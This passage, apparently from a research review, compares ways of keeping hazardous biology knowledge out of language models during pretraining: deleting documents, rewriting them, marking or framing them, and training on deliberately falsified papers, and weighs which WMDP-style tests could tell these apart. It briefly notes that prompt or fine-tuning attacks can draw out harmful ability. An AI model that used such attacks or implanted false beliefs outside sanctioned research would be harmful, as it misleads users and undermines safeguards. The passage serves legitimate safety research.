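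These results support their view that deletion works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies, but they are weak evidence of what either model knew. The items were harmful requests, not factual questions with an answer key. Accuracy may still have affected the scores a little, because the grader considered whether a response succeeded as well as whether the model tried. O'Brien and colleagues report no proxy-knowledge scores for these two models and did not include the model trained on rewritten text.

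### What a fair comparison would need

Shang and colleagues used the released model from *Safety Pretraining* and a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as teachers, training other models to imitate their token-by-token predictions. They tested the teacher trained on rewritten text only on harmful requests and general ability. They ran WMDP only on the filtered teacher, so the scores needed to compare the two are still missing. The filtered teacher scored 24.63 percent on the cloze version of WMDP's biology questions, and 25.19 percent after training on mathematics.

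A WMDP score for Maini and colleagues' models would not have allowed a fair comparison with O'Brien and colleagues' models. The models differ in size (1.7 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and in training text. O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents by subject, whereas Maini and colleagues scored documents for general harm. The categories behind their refusal dialogues include harassment, malware, physical harm, fraud and invasion of privacy. A dry technical article on virology might well score 0 and enter every training mixture unchanged. If so, a WMDP test of their models would mostly measure knowledge of facts from documents that nobody had deleted or rewritten.

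Deletion is also never complete. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing a subject during pretraining, used medicine as a harmless stand-in. At the setting that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, its classifier would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the training text. The researchers used a stricter setting and note that a model's loss on the removed subject falls quickly if even a few such documents remain. A model trained after deletion may therefore have learned some of the facts from documents the classifier missed. That would narrow the gap between it and a model trained on rewritten text, and a tester could wrongly conclude that rewriting had failed to preserve the facts.

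Models could also recover some knowledge by inference. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models trained only on ordinary, safe medical text could still become able to respond to harmful queries, and that prompt or fine-tuning attacks easily brought out this ability. Since WMDP's questions cover facts that are only close to hazardous ones, models may be able to work out some of the answers from general biology, which neither deletion nor rewriting would prevent.

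*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared correction with deletion directly, but it measured their effects on a model's behavior rather than its knowledge of hazardous facts. It studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Replacing selected harmful answers with corrected ones reduced misbehavior more than deleting the same examples did, and it also improved the model's answers to other medical questions. Giving the rewriter an explicit safety instruction had no measurable benefit over a neutral correction.

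That last result comes from an attempt to separate a safety frame from the content inside it, which the comparisons in *Safety Pretraining* do not make. However, these corrections replaced bad advice with good advice, whereas a rewritten hazardous document is supposed to keep its facts, so the advantage of correction does not show whether such facts survive.

Two other methods keep the original sentences and add something to them. Token Inoculation, the marking method of Lee and colleagues, puts a special token before hazardous sentences. It is the closest published example of reframed hazardous biology with WMDP scores. With the marker, the model answered about as many questions correctly as the original model. But it had already learned most of its biology in ordinary pretraining, so the result shows that a new frame need not erase old knowledge. It doesn't show how well a model learns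 a fact that appears only in that frame. Lee and colleagues list marking from the start of pretraining as untested.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does add its frame during pretraining. In a sample of 500 billion tokens, the researchers attached a moral reflection to every document with a harm score of 3 or more (27.6 billion tokens in all). They did the same to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the reflections would not depend on harmful material. The reflections average 53 tokens. Because the documents themselves stay in the training text, no facts are lost through rewriting, and a knowledge test on such a model would come closer to measuring the effect of framing alone.

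### Facts in documents that deny them

A flat denial should presumably weaken learning more than a warning would. *Negation Neglect*, a study from May 2026, tested denials using invented claims. The rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5 percent to 88.6 percent after fine-tuning on documents that called them false, and to 92.4 percent after fine-tuning on documents without the denials. The increase with denials was therefore about 96 percent as large as the increase without them (86.1 versus 89.9 percentage points).

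The position of the denial made a large difference. The models largely learned the denial when it was part of the claim itself. As a made-up example, if a document described the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome and then added that the story was untrue, a model could still learn that the tower had moved. If the document only ever said that the tower did not move to Rome, the model would probably learn that it had stayed in Paris.

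The 88.6 percent figure may underestimate what the models learned, because a model that had learned a claim and also learned that it was false would count as not believing it. The result also eases the concern that truth probes might miss a fact that a model had read about only in articles calling it a myth. The model may well treat the "myth" as true unless the denial is built into the statement.

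Warnings plausibly will not stop a model from learning the facts they accompany, since a writer who warns against using a fact isn't even denying it. But fine-tuning differs from pretraining. Fine-tuning usually concentrates on a small number of claims, whereas a rare technical fact may appear in only a few pretraining documents among millions. The gist of an invented story is probably also easier to learn than an exact quantity or the name of a compound.

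A bigger difference is that a rewrite may omit the crucial detail, in which case no result about framing applies, because the fact is no longer in the text. Maini and colleagues asked their rewriter to make each sentence safe when read alone, which puts the safety framing inside the sentences, where *Negation Neglect* found that denials work. But the rewriter can also make a sentence safe by making it vaguer, without denying anything.

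### Training on deliberately wrong biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had already learned false facts in place of hazardous ones would resist learning the real ones. Anthropic had reported a successful proof of concept. In the last phase of training, O'Brien's team mixed in both sets of papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had falsified, the subtly wrong ones and the ones full of high-school cell biology.

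Training on false biology had a small benefit. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on the real papers, those that had seen the false documents improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, the false documents did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Greater familiarity with biology may have helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the false documents failed to implant coherent beliefs because Claude rewrote each paper separately, so errors in different papers did not have to agree. Incoherent beliefs could explain scores that did not fall, but not scores that rose.

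Another possibility is that some true facts remained in the rewritten text. A paper with errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice presumably still contains many correct sentences. O'Brien and colleagues say that wrong information cannot teach a model correct facts "if done correctly", but a language model that rewrites thousands of papers will not always do it correctly. Leftover facts seem a less likely explanation for the version full of high-school biology.

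Wrong answers had a different effect in a randomized experiment by Lee and colleagues, which varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30 to 100 percent. Accuracy with the marker rose with that share. But most of these runs trained the model directly on answer letters, and a model can learn to give wrong letters after a marker without losing the facts. The experiment therefore does not show that false documents would remove knowledge either.

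The false-biology experiment is in some respects closer to pretraining on rewrites than *Negation Neglect* is, because its documents were added before training had finished and covered the subject that WMDP tests. However, false documents are meant to replace the facts, whereas rewritten ones are meant to keep them, so the experiment's failure to suppress proxy knowledge is not evidence that rewriting preserves it.

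The experiment matters more for interpreting a future comparison, where the control would be a model trained on deleted text. Scores for that kind of model rose after exposure to false biology, so if a model trained on rewritten text scored a few points higher than the control, that would be weak evidence that rewriting had preserved facts.

### Which tests could tell the difference

Some published tests would respond to a real difference in facts between the two models, and others would respond mainly to style. All of them can mislead in some way:

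| Test | Likely result if rewriting kept more facts | How style could produce or hide a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lettered WMDP questions | Higher score for the rewriting model | Familiar vocabulary helps it eliminate options |
| Cloze questions | Higher score for the rewriting model | The listed answer may use words that the rewrites avoid |
| Free answers | More correct answers | Disclaimers and refusals may replace the answer |
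| Loss on research papers | Slightly lower loss | Unfamiliar scientific prose can outweigh the facts |
| Harmful requests | No predictable result | Willingness to help dominates |

The cloze test is probably the best starting point, partly because it has more statistical power. Suppose a model trained on rewritten text scored halfway between O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model and their unfiltered one. On the 868 lettered questions, it would score 4.3 points higher than the filtered model, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a single test could easily miss the difference. On the 1,076 cloze questions, the difference would be 6.0 points with a standard error of about 1.9, which is much easier to detect.

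Cloze scores are biased too, toward whichever model learned the tester's wording. Using several paraphrases of each answer, as Janeiro and colleagues did, would reduce this bias. The paraphrases would need plain words as well as technical ones, since a model may learn a fact from a rewrite in the style of a podcast or classroom lecture without learning the scientific name.

Free-response questions are a useful check because they give the model no options to guess from. If the model trained on rewritten text also gave more correct answers here, shortcuts based on the options could not explain its lead. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because a model that learned from warnings may give a warning instead of the fact.

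O'Brien and colleagues' test with and without a source passage could help with that problem. If the model trained on rewritten text did badly even when given a passage containing the answer, its training had probably changed how it responds to the subject, and its low score without the passage would be weak evidence about what it knew. If it did well with the passage and badly without it, missing facts would be the more likely explanation.

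Another way to check a low score is to train both models further on unrelated text. If the rewriting model's score rose and the deletion model's did not, that would suggest the rewriting model had already learned the facts when it scored low. The only linear probes that could help are those that rank right and wrong answers to the same question.
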